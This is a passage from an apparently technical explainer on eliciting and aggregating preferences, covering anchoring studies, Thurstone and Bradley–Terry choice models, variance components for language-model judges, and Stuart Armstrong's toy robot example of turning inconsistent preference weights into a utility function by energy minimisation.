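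The weights are more vulnerable, even when they aren't in dollars. In another experiment, 59 people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. The half who had first considered a hypothetical minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for the half who had first considered three minutes. If the weight of a preference can double this way, a researcher who asks about two preferences in different weeks can't assume that the person is using the same scale both times.

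Later research found smaller effects. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of how irrelevant numbers affect the prices people state. The average correlation between the number and the price was 0.27. It was 0.42 when the number seemed relevant and 0.21 when it was obviously random, which would explain about 4% of the variation in prices. In the keyboard experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review that covers judgements of all kinds, found a large effect overall but a reduced or absent one for random numbers. A threefold difference in price is therefore probably not typical, but a researcher should still avoid putting any number in the question, because numbers that seem relevant have more influence than random ones.

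Sometimes a person may not even favor one outcome over another until asked. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe three studies in which some people had no prior sense whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. Armstrong's "a bit of both" therefore seems about right. For familiar things, the question mostly reveals which outcome a person prefers and partly creates the strength of that preference, but for unfamiliar things it may create both.

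### Does being asked have lasting effects?

Being asked a question may also change the person afterwards. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and Miles, 2016) combined 116 tests in which researchers asked people what they intended or expected to do. Asking made people somewhat more likely to do it, with an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations.

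The effect is smaller in better evidence. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) found an average effect of 0.06 across 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants. Only six trials had plans published in advance, which makes it harder to report just the favourable results. Together, those six showed no effect (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04). The largest, with nearly 40,000 people, tested whether a questionnaire made them more likely to attend bowel cancer screening.

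This eases the worry that a survey will permanently alter its respondents. But it is weak evidence about whether one answer affects the next a few minutes later. The noise experiments suggest that it does. Most of the trials also concerned familiar activities like exercise and drinking, and people presumably already had preferences about those. A question about Neanderthals could have more effect on someone who had never thought about them.

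### Whether longer thought gives better answers

Armstrong regards the answers that come after the first one or two as tainted. A reader of his post about the violin asked whether it might be the other way round, since we usually expect people's opinions to become more valid the longer they think about a subject.

The reader is clearly right in some cases. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they believe it would make them happy and respected. If they learn that it would do neither, they should change their mind, and Armstrong agrees. On his account, they really wanted happiness and respect. Thinking longer can also bring up considerations that a first reaction leaves out, as when Maya remembers the vet bills.

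But answers can converge without getting any better. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students consider a hypothetical payment of either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid against each other to be paid for listening to the noise. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together. Yet the bids in the 10-cent groups never approached those in the dollar groups, and the average payment was 8 cents in the former and 59 cents in the latter. A student who saw their group's bids converge might well have thought the group was discovering what the noise was worth.

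These students were bidding repeatedly on something they had little to gain from reflecting on, so the experiment doesn't refute the reader's view. A better test would be to give similar people different phrasings of the question, let them think for a week, and see whether their answers move closer together. That would show whether thinking removes some of the influence of the wording or only makes people more settled in their first answers.

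A researcher can record a person's first answer, let them think, and record their second answer separately. Many people would rather be judged by their considered opinions than by their first reactions. If someone holds this meta-preference strongly, the researcher has a reason to rely more on the second answer.

### Preferences that depend on circumstances

Some answers change from day to day because the preference depends on the day. A reader pointed out that he might prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which seems to break the rule that J(s′, s) = −J(s, s′). Armstrong replied that this was a conditional preference. If the model includes the day, or what the person has eaten recently, the two judgements compare different states and don't conflict. The reader wasn't entirely satisfied, because he thought that if a condition on a preference about fruit is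 so easy to overlook, there may be many others that nobody has noticed.

People who are wrong about their future tastes are harder to deal with. Someone may want an apple today and expect to want one tomorrow, but then want an orange instead. No question asked today can reveal this. Armstrong calls it a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time. The researcher could repeat the question on several days, spaced well apart, and note the circumstances each time. The person might also have a general wish to be free to follow their tastes as they change, which a question today could reveal.

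Other conditional preferences could again allow persuasion. If someone says "If I hear a convincing argument that X is good, I want to prefer X", a questioner could take that as permission to argue for hours. Armstrong therefore accepts such conditions only if a short piece of information can satisfy them. He also notes that many incompatible theories can sound convincing when explained at length, so the wish to believe convincing theories doesn't favour any one of them.

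### Unfamiliar situations

Hypothetical questions can also be about situations very different from the person's own. If a well-off person says that they would ask their personal accountant for advice on being poor, they have misunderstood the situation, and a researcher can ignore the answer. Armstrong also imagines a well-off person who says they would save if they were poor, but who would spend if they actually became poor. It isn't obvious which preference to use. The person prefers saving now, but would abandon that preference if they became poor. They don't have the preference for spending and may never have it, and it could depend on whether they lost their money through illness, alcoholism or a bad investment. If an AI used that preference, it could influence the answer by choosing how the person became poor. Armstrong doesn't choose between the two preferences, and hopes that the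 final utility function will be acceptable either way.

For more extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world of conscious plants, he recommends giving the answer less weight, because the person has no experience of them and the associations that normally give a word its meaning may no longer hold. "Natural" food, for example, usually suggests food that is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. In a world where food can have one of these qualities without the others, it is better to ask about each quality than about naturalness. The researcher decides to reduce the weight, even though the person may feel completely certain of the answer.

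Armstrong says that instead of reducing the weight, one could equally well treat it as more uncertain. In a least-squares fit, though, the two can give different results. Suppose someone prefers one strange world to another with a weight of 8. Halving the weight halves the difference in utility between those worlds. Making it more uncertain only allows other comparisons to override it, and if there are no others, the difference remains 8. Unfamiliar situations have the fewest other comparisons, so extra uncertainty may have no effect in the cases where Armstrong wants caution.

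Armstrong also suggests avoiding some situations. If people made computer copies of themselves that were similar but not identical, it might be unclear whether anything they valued had survived. An AI could try to work out what they would prefer in such a world, but Armstrong thinks it may be better to avoid it. He would give morally ambiguous situations a slightly negative value by default, which other preferences could outweigh. Strangeness alone wouldn't lower a situation's value, so a future with spaceships and present-day morality would get no penalty.

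## Estimating a mean weight and a standard deviation

An agent can answer a question about two outcomes by choosing one or by reporting how strongly it prefers one, as a rating or a price. A researcher can average the reported strengths, but if the agent only chooses, the researcher has to infer the strength of its preference from how often it makes the same choice.

### When the agent reports a strength

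If the agent gives the answers w₁, …, wₙ over n askings, the mean weight m is their average, and the standard deviation is

s = √( Σ(wᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) ).

The researcher has to decide what to average over. In Armstrong's violin example, someone prices a violin at different times of day and in response to different wordings, and the prices average about 5.5. They vary with the time of day and with whether the description includes the word "handmade". Because there are fewer evening prices, Armstrong suggests counting those more heavily, which raises the average a little. The effect can be larger. If eight morning prices average 5 and two evening prices average 8, the plain mean is 5.6, but counting morning and evening equally makes it 6.5.

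People may also find it hard to use one scale for everything. Someone who rates losing a pen at 1 out of 10 and losing a hand at 10 doesn't think that ten lost pens are as bad as a lost hand. They rated the hand at 10 because the scale goes no higher. Asking people to choose between options avoids this problem.

### When the agent only chooses

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to get numbers from choices. A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions doesn't always pick the same one. Thurstone explained this by supposing that how good a sample looks to that person varies from one occasion to the next.

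In the modern version, each outcome x has a utility that follows a normal distribution with mean μₓ and standard deviation σₓ. Each time the researcher asks, both outcomes get a new value from their distributions, and the agent picks whichever is higher. If the two values are independent, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μₓ − μᵧ and variance σₓ² + σᵧ². The agent picks x when the difference is above zero, so

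P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this formula to estimate the utilities that language models assign to 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty.

Suppose an agent picks x over y 84% of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the gap between the two means is about one standard deviation of the difference. If each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the gap is about 1.41. If each has a standard deviation of 3, the gap is about 4.24. The choices are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to fix the unit by assumption. In the simplest version of his law, Thurstone gave every outcome the same standard deviation and used that as the unit.

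The Bradley–Terry model, which Wojtowicz and colleagues applied to the features of films and moral dilemmas, is the logistic variant. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets it out, each outcome has a strength λ, and the difference in strength is the logarithm of the odds:

log( P(x over y) / P(y over x) ) = λₓ − λᵧ.

At 84% the odds are 5.25 to 1 and the gap is 1.66. A Thurstone gap of 1 represents the same strength of preference in different units. The two models give very similar results unless the choices are lopsided.

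| How often the agent picks x | Thurstone gap, in standard deviations of the difference | Bradley–Terry gap, in log odds | Standard error of the Thurstone gap after 100 independent askings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| 84% | 0.99 | 1.66 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.94 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | none |

The last column gives the uncertainty of each estimate. Thurstone warned that proportions near 0 or 1 are less reliable and should count for less. If y is chosen once in 100 choices, the gap is 2.33. It falls to 2.05 if y is chosen twice, and is infinite if y is never chosen.

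With many outcomes, each utility depends on many comparisons, so its uncertainty is harder to calculate. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* reports that some researchers gave up on Thurstone's simple analysis because they had no good way to put error bars on the results. The paper obtains error bars by simulating paired-comparison experiments many times.

Thurstone's model can also fit meaningless data well. In the documentation for a program that fits the model, William Revelle gives the example of 100 random rankings, which the model fits almost perfectly. Random rankings place any one outcome above any other about half the time, which is what the model predicts when all the outcomes have roughly equal utilities. A researcher should therefore check that the fitted utilities predict new choices better than a coin toss.

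### Strength and consistency

Armstrong gives each comparison its own standard deviation, whereas Thurstone gives one to each outcome. Suppose someone choosing between tea, coffee and wine likes the idea of wine only when the wording of the question makes them think of the evening. Their answers will vary when wine is an option, but hardly at all when the choice is between tea and coffee. Thurstone's model represents this with a large standard deviation for wine. Armstrong would record a large standard deviation for each of the two comparisons that include wine, and a small one for the comparison between tea and coffee.

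However, some variation is specific to a pair of outcomes. A choice between tea and coffee may bring caffeine to mind, when a choice between either drink and wine does not. Suppose the reported strengths for tea over coffee have a standard deviation of 5, while each comparison with wine has a standard deviation of 1. No set of varying utilities for the three drinks could produce these numbers, because the gap between tea and coffee would have to equal the gap between tea and wine plus the gap between wine and coffee. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, which here is 2. Armstrong's scheme can record such a case, but it leaves more to estimate. For the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues, Thurstone's model needs 500 standard deviations, but those outcomes form 124,750 pairs.

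A bigger difference is that the frequency of a choice depends on the agent's consistency as well as on how much it cares. Suppose a tenant prefers a blue front door to a green one with a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. She also prefers having a garden, with a weight of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The weight for the door is five standard deviations above zero, so she picks the blue door almost every time. The weight for the garden is one standard deviation above zero, so she picks the garden 84% of the time. Someone judging by her choices alone would conclude that the door matters to her at least five times as much as the garden, but it matters only a hundredth as much.

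If the tenant picks blue for the door 20 times out of 20, the best-fitting gap is infinite, because with any finite gap the tenant would occasionally pick green. The researcher can conclude only that the gap is probably not small. A gap of less than about 1.1 standard deviations would produce 20 identical answers less than 5% of the time. After 200 identical answers, this lower limit rises to about 2.2, although the tenant cares no more about the door than before. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by the research ideas they produce, reports only the order of two models when one wins essentially every comparison with the other, and doesn't interpret the size of the gap.

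The problem can also arise when no choice is unanimous. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows that two unequal gaps can produce the same choice frequencies. Suppose three handwriting samples have means of 0, 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4.5. Judges prefer the second sample to the first 71% of the time, and the third to the second also 71% of the time, even though the second gap is 50% larger. The larger gap is exactly offset by greater disagreement about the third sample.

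Reported strengths don't have this defect, because the size of the answer and its variability are measured separately. But they do have the anchoring and scale problems that choices mostly avoid. A researcher who can collect both might use choices to check the direction of a preference and reports to estimate its weight.

### Where the spread comes from

A standard deviation is more useful if the researcher knows what produces it. Answers may vary with the phrasing, the order of the options, the occasion, or for no reason that anyone can identify. A simple model is

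answer = μ + phrasing effect + order effect + occasion effect + residual.

If these effects are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the variance of a single answer. Statisticians call them variance components. Armstrong expected something like this in *One-step hypothetical preferences*, where he argued that when different questions lead to contradictory answers, the pattern of contradictions is itself relevant information.

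The sources matter because very different agents can produce the same average. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical judges who each pick option A half the time. One picks at random, whatever the wording. The other always picks A with half of the phrasings and B with the rest. A Thurstone model fitted to the overall frequencies gives both judges a gap of zero. To distinguish them, a researcher has to repeat the same phrasing. The random judge will give the same answer only half the time, while the other will give it every time.

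The repeated questions need varied phrasings to show how much the wording matters. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, notes that asking a language model the same question repeatedly measures only the randomness in how it generates text. The second judge would have looked perfectly reliable if the researcher had used a single phrasing.

Feng and colleagues therefore combine every phrasing with both orders of the options and ask each combination several times. They get the phrasing component by comparing the averages for different phrasings, and the order component by comparing the averages for the two orders. They can also detect interactions, such as a tendency to favour the first option only under some phrasings. The remaining variation is between identical askings. To measure the effect of the occasion, the researcher would also have to ask each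 phrasing on several days. If one phrasing is used only on Monday and another only on Tuesday, the researcher can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the day.

When the researcher asks each phrasing only a few times, the estimated phrasing component comes out too large, because the averages for different phrasings differ by chance even if the wording has no effect. Feng and colleagues checked this by giving a language model identical inputs and labelling them as different phrasings, so the true component was zero. With two askings of each, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041. A correction based on how often identical askings agree brought it to −0.005. With reported strengths, the researcher can make a similar correction by dividing the residual variance by the number of askings per phrasing and subtracting the result from the variance of the phrasing averages.

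Option order needs different treatment from phrasing because there are only two orders but countless phrasings. The researcher can use both orders equally often, which removes the order effect from the mean altogether. Mazeika and colleagues do this, and they treat a model that always picks the first option as indifferent. *What Proves You Wrong* instead sets aside comparisons in which the winner changes with the order and reports them separately, since averaging would hide that the judge couldn't settle them. The two approaches are compatible, because the researcher can treat an average of 50% as a reasonable estimate of the preference and still record that the answers depended entirely on the order.

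### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation measures how much an agent's answers vary, and the standard error measures how uncertain their mean is. Asking more questions can make the mean more precise, but it won't make the answers less variable. A large standard error is therefore only a reason to ask more questions, while a large standard deviation may be a reason to give the preference less influence.

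How much more precise the estimate becomes depends on which questions the researcher adds. Suppose a researcher asks about one preference in four phrasings, five times each. The average strengths for the four phrasings are 23, 21, 19 and 17, and the answers to each phrasing have a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 20.

Answers to the same phrasing are much closer to each other than to the rest, so the 20 answers are not independent. If the four phrasings are a sample of all the ways to ask the question, the researcher has four independent results, which are the averages 23, 21, 19 and 17. Their standard deviation is 2.58, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 1.29. Treating all 20 answers as independent would understate the standard error as 0.55, which is their standard deviation of 2.47 divided by √20.

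The difference is large enough to change conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 18.8 to 21.2 with the wrong standard error and from 15.9 to 24.1 with the right one. Another preference with a weight of 23 would seem clearly stronger under the first interval but not under the second.

If a researcher cared only about these four phrasings, the choice of phrasing would add no uncertainty, and the standard error would be 1/√20, or 0.22. This might make sense for a form whose wording will never change. But values should not depend on a particular form's wording, so 1.29 is normally the right figure for a preference. The figure of 0.55 is wrong in both cases.

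The variance components also explain how to improve the estimate. The variance of the four averages is 6.67, of which 0.2 comes from the residual variation (1² divided by 5 askings). That leaves 6.47 for the phrasing. The standard deviation of a single answer to a new phrasing is therefore √(6.47 + 1) = 2.73, slightly more than the 2.47 from pooling all 20 answers. With p phrasings and n askings of each, the standard error of the mean is

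√( 6.47/p + 1/(pn) ).

| Phrasings | Askings of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.61 |

Asking the same four questions 400 times instead of 20 barely reduces the standard error, while using 20 different phrasings once each more than halves it. A researcher who wrongly treated the 400 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.12, about a tenth of the true figure.

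*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of language models grading writing. It measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the writing itself. When differences between phrasings and between models count as error, a single score had a reliability of 0.74. Asking five times with one phrasing raised this to 0.78, and asking once with each of four phrasings raised it to 0.84. Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so these figures illustrate the calculation but don't show how much real models' scores depend on wording.

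*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds that the mistake is serious with real data too. When language models rated the safety of chatbot responses or the ideology of political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety ratings, however, the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, and most of the variance came from the choice of rating model. Wording is not always the main source of variation, so a researcher has to measure each source.

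Four phrasings are too few to measure the phrasing component well. In the example, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the phrasing averages runs from about 1.5 to 9.6. Kishore recommends using six to ten phrasings and deciding what the question is about before writing any of them. A version that introduces a new consideration is a different question and makes the spread look too large, while using only nearly identical versions makes it look too small. The standard deviation of a weight therefore depends partly on which wordings the researcher accepts as the same question. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting any data.

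### What choices between pairs cannot reveal

The formula for P(x over y) assumed that the utilities of the two outcomes vary independently. Thurstone doubted that this was always true. Someone in a generous mood may see more merit in both handwriting samples, which makes their values rise and fall together. Alternatively, one excellent sample may make the other look worse by contrast, so that one value rises as the other falls. His full law includes a correlation r between the two values, and the standard deviation of the difference becomes

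√(σₓ² + σᵧ² − 2rσₓσᵧ).

If both standard deviations are 1 and r is 0, an agent that picks x 84% of the time has a gap of about 1.41. If r is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 1, so the same choices imply a gap of about 1.

With n outcomes, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with one observed frequency. Thurstone noted that if every pair can have its own correlation, each new frequency adds a new unknown, so asking about more pairs always leaves more unknowns than observations. If all pairs share one correlation, five outcomes are just enough, with ten frequencies and nine unknowns. If the correlation is zero, as Mazeika and colleagues assume, four outcomes are enough.

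*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. For three or more outcomes, infinitely many combinations of means, spreads and correlations produce exactly the same choices between pairs, so the researcher can't tell them apart however much pairwise data they collect. Asking the agent to pick the best of three outcomes solves this problem.

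An old puzzle about buses shows that two different sets of utilities can produce the same choices between pairs but different choices among three options. A passenger likes red and blue buses equally on average, but prefers red on some days and blue on others. Two companies run red buses, and the passenger likes them equally too. Offered any two of the three buses, the passenger picks each half the time. If the three buses' utilities are independent and equally variable, the passenger offered all three picks each a third of the time. But if the two red buses are almost interchangeable, their utilities rise and fall together, and the passenger picks the blue bus about half the time and each red bus about a quarter of the time.

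Even three-way choices don't fully determine an agent's utilities, because adding the same amount to every utility changes no choice, and neither does multiplying every utility by the same positive number. Choices therefore reveal only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, and they can't be used to detect a mood that improves every outcome equally. Armstrong's method doesn't need to detect such a mood, because adding a constant to every outcome's utility doesn't change which actions are best.

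All these models also assume that an agent's answers vary around a single set of mean utilities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that several distinct rankings can underlie a language model's average choices. However, its test rules out only models in which every outcome has the same independent noise.

### Choosing the next question

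The standard errors in the earlier table suggest which choices to ask about next. For the same number of questions, a pair that the agent finds difficult gives a more precise estimate than one with an obvious answer. A question where the agent picks one option 50% of the time provides about nine times as much information about the gap as one where it picks an option 99% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues use this idea to avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs. They begin with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit a Thurstone model to the answers. They then ask about some of the remaining pairs whose estimated utilities are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons, fit the model again, and repeat. For the same number of questions, this gave more accurate results than choosing pairs at random.

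The procedure needs some changes to suit partial preferences. A kayak and a fall in global poverty differ in many ways, so a researcher who wants single-change comparisons must choose from a list of suitable pairs. Earlier answers can determine the next pair, but the researcher should still draw the phrasing at random from a list fixed in advance. Because a person's earlier answers affect their later ones, the method works best with language models, or with a different person for each question if the aim is to describe a group.

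When the agent always gives the same answer, the researcher can make the choice harder by adding something to the option it rejects. If a tenant always picks the flat with the blue door, the researcher might offer her a lower rent on the one with the green door. If she picks each flat half the time when the green door saves her £2 a month, the blue door is worth about £2 a month to her. GPT-4o preferred a car to $1,000 but preferred $10,000 to the car, and Mazeika and colleagues judged it indifferent at $3,000. These comparisons involve two changes, so they measure a preference relative to money. But in Thurstone's model, the agent chooses each option half the time exactly when the means are equal, whatever the spreads and correlation, so the balancing amount measures the strength of the preference separately from its consistency.

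The researcher also has to decide whether to rephrase a question or repeat it in the same words. Messing recommends estimating the variance components in a small pilot study, then calculating which additions would reduce the error most. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge for language models, asking every question three times in the same words produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on such a pilot with the same budget.

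For the preference with a mean of 20, new phrasings would be the better purchase, provided that they cost nothing to write. Separating the phrasing component from the residual does require at least two askings of some phrasings, but the pilot can supply those. If writing and checking a phrasing costs c times as much as one asking, the error is smallest for a given budget when the number of askings per phrasing is close to

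√( c × residual variance / phrasing variance ).

With variances of 1 and 6.47, if writing a phrasing takes as much effort as asking it 20 times, the best number of times to ask each phrasing is √(20/6.47), or about 1.8. Even then, the researcher should ask each one only twice before writing another.

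## Worked example: from a robot's answers to a utility function

Once a researcher has a mean weight for each preference, they can combine the weights into a utility function. Armstrong shows how in *Full toy model for preference learning*, an October 2019 post about an imaginary robot. The robot works in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt, which carries red cubes ("rubes") and blue eggs ("bleggs") from left to right and out of the room. The belt moves one square at each of a thousand time steps, and the robot can take a step, pick up an object next to it or put one down. Someone trained the robot sloppily to sort the objects into a rube bin and a blegg bin, so it has many separate opinions about where objects should be, and these are not entirely consistent.

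### The robot's answers

The researcher asks the robot to compare situations that differ only in the position of one object. The basic calculation uses the mean weights and leaves out the standard deviations.

| Preference | Mean weight for a rube | Mean weight for a blegg |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |

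The robot cares less about bleggs, so their weights are 3 lower. The last weight would be −1, but weights can't be negative, so Armstrong sets it to zero and treats the preference as nonexistent. The robot also dislikes it when an object on the belt moves one square to the right, and it very slightly prefers some floor tiles to others.

Most of the robot's other opinions are composite preferences. If the researcher asks whether a rube is better in the rube bin or on the belt, the robot compares the bin with the floor and the floor with the belt, then combines the two results. The researcher leaves these combined answers out of the table.

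The rube weights are slightly inconsistent. The robot says that moving a rube from the wrong bin to the floor is worth 12, moving it from the floor to the right bin is worth another 12, and moving it from the wrong bin to the right one is worth 20. In a utility function, the first two values must add up to the third, which would have to be 24, so no utility function can match all three answers.

### Why adding up the preferences fails

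In his first, simpler method, Armstrong turned each preference into a utility function that gave +½ to the better outcome, −½ to the worse one and 0 to everything else. He then multiplied each function by its weight and added the results.

For the robot, this gives a rube in the right bin a utility of 20/2 + 12/2 = 16 and a rube in the wrong bin a utility of −16. The difference is 32, although the robot said 20 when asked directly and its other two answers imply 24.

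*Toy model piece #5* shows the problem with five preferences, each with a weight of 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. A wins two comparisons and gets a utility of 1. B wins three and loses one, so it also gets 1, even though the agent prefers A to B. If the researcher also asks about F and the agent prefers B to F, B moves above A. An outcome can therefore rise in the ranking just because the researcher compared it with a larger number of bad alternatives.

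The gap between A and C is wrong too. With only the preferences for A over B and B over C, the gap would be 1. Adding the preference for A over C doubles it to 2, although the other two preferences already implied that A was better than C. When a direct answer agrees with an indirect one, we should be more confident about the gap, but we shouldn't make it larger.

### Energy minimisation

Armstrong's solution was to treat each weight as a target for the gap between two utilities. If a preference with weight w is the only one that involves two outcomes, their utilities should differ by w. When the targets conflict, he chooses the utility function that minimises the total energy, which for single comparisons is

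the sum, over all preferences, of w × (gap − w)².

The outcomes are like points on a line, with a spring between each pair the agent has compared. The weight sets both the spring's relaxed length and its stiffness. If the springs can't all relax at once, the points settle where the total strain is smallest, and the stiff springs stay closest to their relaxed lengths.

The weight determines both how large the gap should be and how much it matters if the gap is wrong. Armstrong uses one weight for both because people who weakly prefer one outcome to another usually think it is only slightly better and don't much mind which they get. He accepts that these could be separate in other kinds of agent.

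To apply this to the robot, let x be how much better the right bin is than the floor, and y how much better the floor is than the wrong bin. Let a be the weight for right bin over wrong bin, and b the weight for each of the other two preferences. The energy is

a(x + y − a)² + b(x − b)² + b(y − b)².

At the minimum, a small change in x or y makes no difference to the energy, so both derivatives are zero:

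a(x + y − a) + b(x − b) = 0
a(x + y − a) + b(y − b) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y, and substituting this back gives

x = y = (a² + b²) / (2a + b).

For rubes, a is 20 and b is 12, so x = 544/52, or about 10.46. For bleggs, a is 17 and b is 9, so x = 370/43, or about 8.60. If an object on the floor has a utility of 0, a rube is worth 10.46 in the right bin and −10.46 in the wrong one, while a blegg is worth 8.60 or −8.60.

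The rube answers disagreed by 4, and the method divides this error among the three preferences. The gap between the two bins comes out at 20.92, which is 0.92 more than the robot reported. The other two gaps are each 1.54 too small. The errors are inversely proportional to the weights, so the strongest preference is adjusted the least.

In the example with A, B and C, all the weights are 1, so the formula gives 2/3 for each step and 4/3 for the gap between A and C, a compromise between the direct answer of 1 and the indirect answer of 2. D and E end up exactly 1 below B, and adding F no longer moves B above A.

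However, using the weight as a measure of importance has an awkward side effect. Suppose the two comparisons with the floor keep their weights of 12, but the robot gives a different answer when asked to compare the bins directly. The table shows the fitted gap between the bins under Armstrong's rule and under an ordinary least-squares fit, in which every comparison counts equally.

| Direct answer for right bin over wrong bin | Gap under Armstrong's rule | Gap if all comparisons count equally |
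|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 15.4 | 11.3 |
| 12 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| 24 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Under Armstrong's rule, a robot that reports a weight of 1 gets almost the same gap as one that reports 20, and raising the answer from 1 to 5 makes the gap smaller. If the robot says that it doesn't care which bin the rube is in, the answer has no effect, because the rule gives a weight of zero no importance. The two rules differ by only 0.4 for the robot's actual answers, so this doesn't affect Armstrong's example much. But "I don't mind" can be a firm and informative answer, and a researcher who expects to hear it often should measure importance separately.

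### How well one utility function fits

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) similarly uses least squares to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The method splits the comparisons into a part that fits a single scale and a remainder made up of loops. If the remainder is small, the scale accounts for most of the data.

When all the robot's comparisons count equally, the fitted gaps for rubes are 10.67, 10.67 and 21.33, and each differs from the robot's answer by 1.33. The squares of these errors add up to 5.33, while the squares of the answers add up to 688. The remainder is therefore under 1%, so a utility function captures almost all of the information in the robot's answers. The earlier loop of mousse, cherry pie and maple pie is the opposite extreme. If its three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three desserts the same utility, and the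 remainder is 100%.

The method also distinguishes loops of three outcomes, like the desserts, from longer ones. If someone compares only neighbouring cities around Australia's coast and finds each one nicer than the last, all the way round, their answers about any three cities are consistent. The contradiction appears only over the complete circuit, so a researcher who checked the answers three at a time would miss it.

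A commenter in the discussion *inferring utility functions* notes that a best approximation exists however inconsistent the preferences are, but finds it "kind of scary" to use one when they are highly inconsistent. The energy-minimising formula produces a list of numbers for the desserts just as it does for the robot, so a reader can't tell from the numbers alone how inconsistent the preferences were. Reporting the size of the remainder alongside the utility function would at least show that.

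### Bleggs on the conveyor belt

A perfect fit can still be misleading if some comparisons are missing. The robot prefers a blegg on the belt to be further left, but none of its preferences link positions on the belt to the floor or the rest of the room. Its answers therefore don't determine whether a blegg is better on the belt or on the floor.

Armstrong fills this gap with his default rule for unlinked groups, which gives each group the same average utility. The floor and the two bins average zero, because the bins are equally far above and below the floor, so the positions on the belt must average zero as well. If there are four positions and each square to the right lowers utility by 1, their utilities are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. This makes a blegg at the left end of the belt better than one on the floor. A robot holding a blegg at the last time step, too far from the bins to reach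 them, would put it on the belt if it could, although none of its answers support this preference.

Armstrong calls these "very odd values" and says that by common sense they would never be positive. The problem is smaller for rubes because the robot prefers the floor to the belt with a weight of 2. If that weight applies to the average position on the belt, the utilities are −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5, all below the floor's utility.

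A reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why unlinked groups should have the same average. Armstrong replied that there was no information to distinguish between them. That is a reason not to favour either group, but equal averages are still a definite claim about how the groups compare, and a reader of the finished utility function couldn't tell that the claim came from a default. Asking the robot to compare a blegg at the left end of the belt with a blegg on the floor could link the groups. But if it answers that they are equally good, the weight is zero and Armstrong's rule discards the answer, so the groups stay unlinked. If the rule kept the answer, the four positions would be worth 0, −1, −2 and −3.

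### Applying the meta-preferences

In Armstrong's example, the robot thinks that the belt utilities are ugly and unjustified. It has two meta-preferences, that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should be symmetric and that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Meta-preferences change the weights rather than changing the utilities directly, and the researcher then minimises the energy again.

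The symmetry meta-preference has a weight of 1, so it moves each weight by 1 towards the symmetric version, lowering the rube weights and raising the blegg weights.

| | Rubes, before | Rubes, after | Bleggs, before | Bleggs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Utility in the right bin | 10.46 | 9.84 | 8.60 | 9.22 |

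The robot still cares slightly more about rubes. The symmetry meta-preference would need a weight of 1.5 to remove the difference, because the original weights were 3 apart and it moves both toward each other. A meta-preference therefore doesn't automatically overrule the preferences below it, and a weak preference for consistency has only a small effect.

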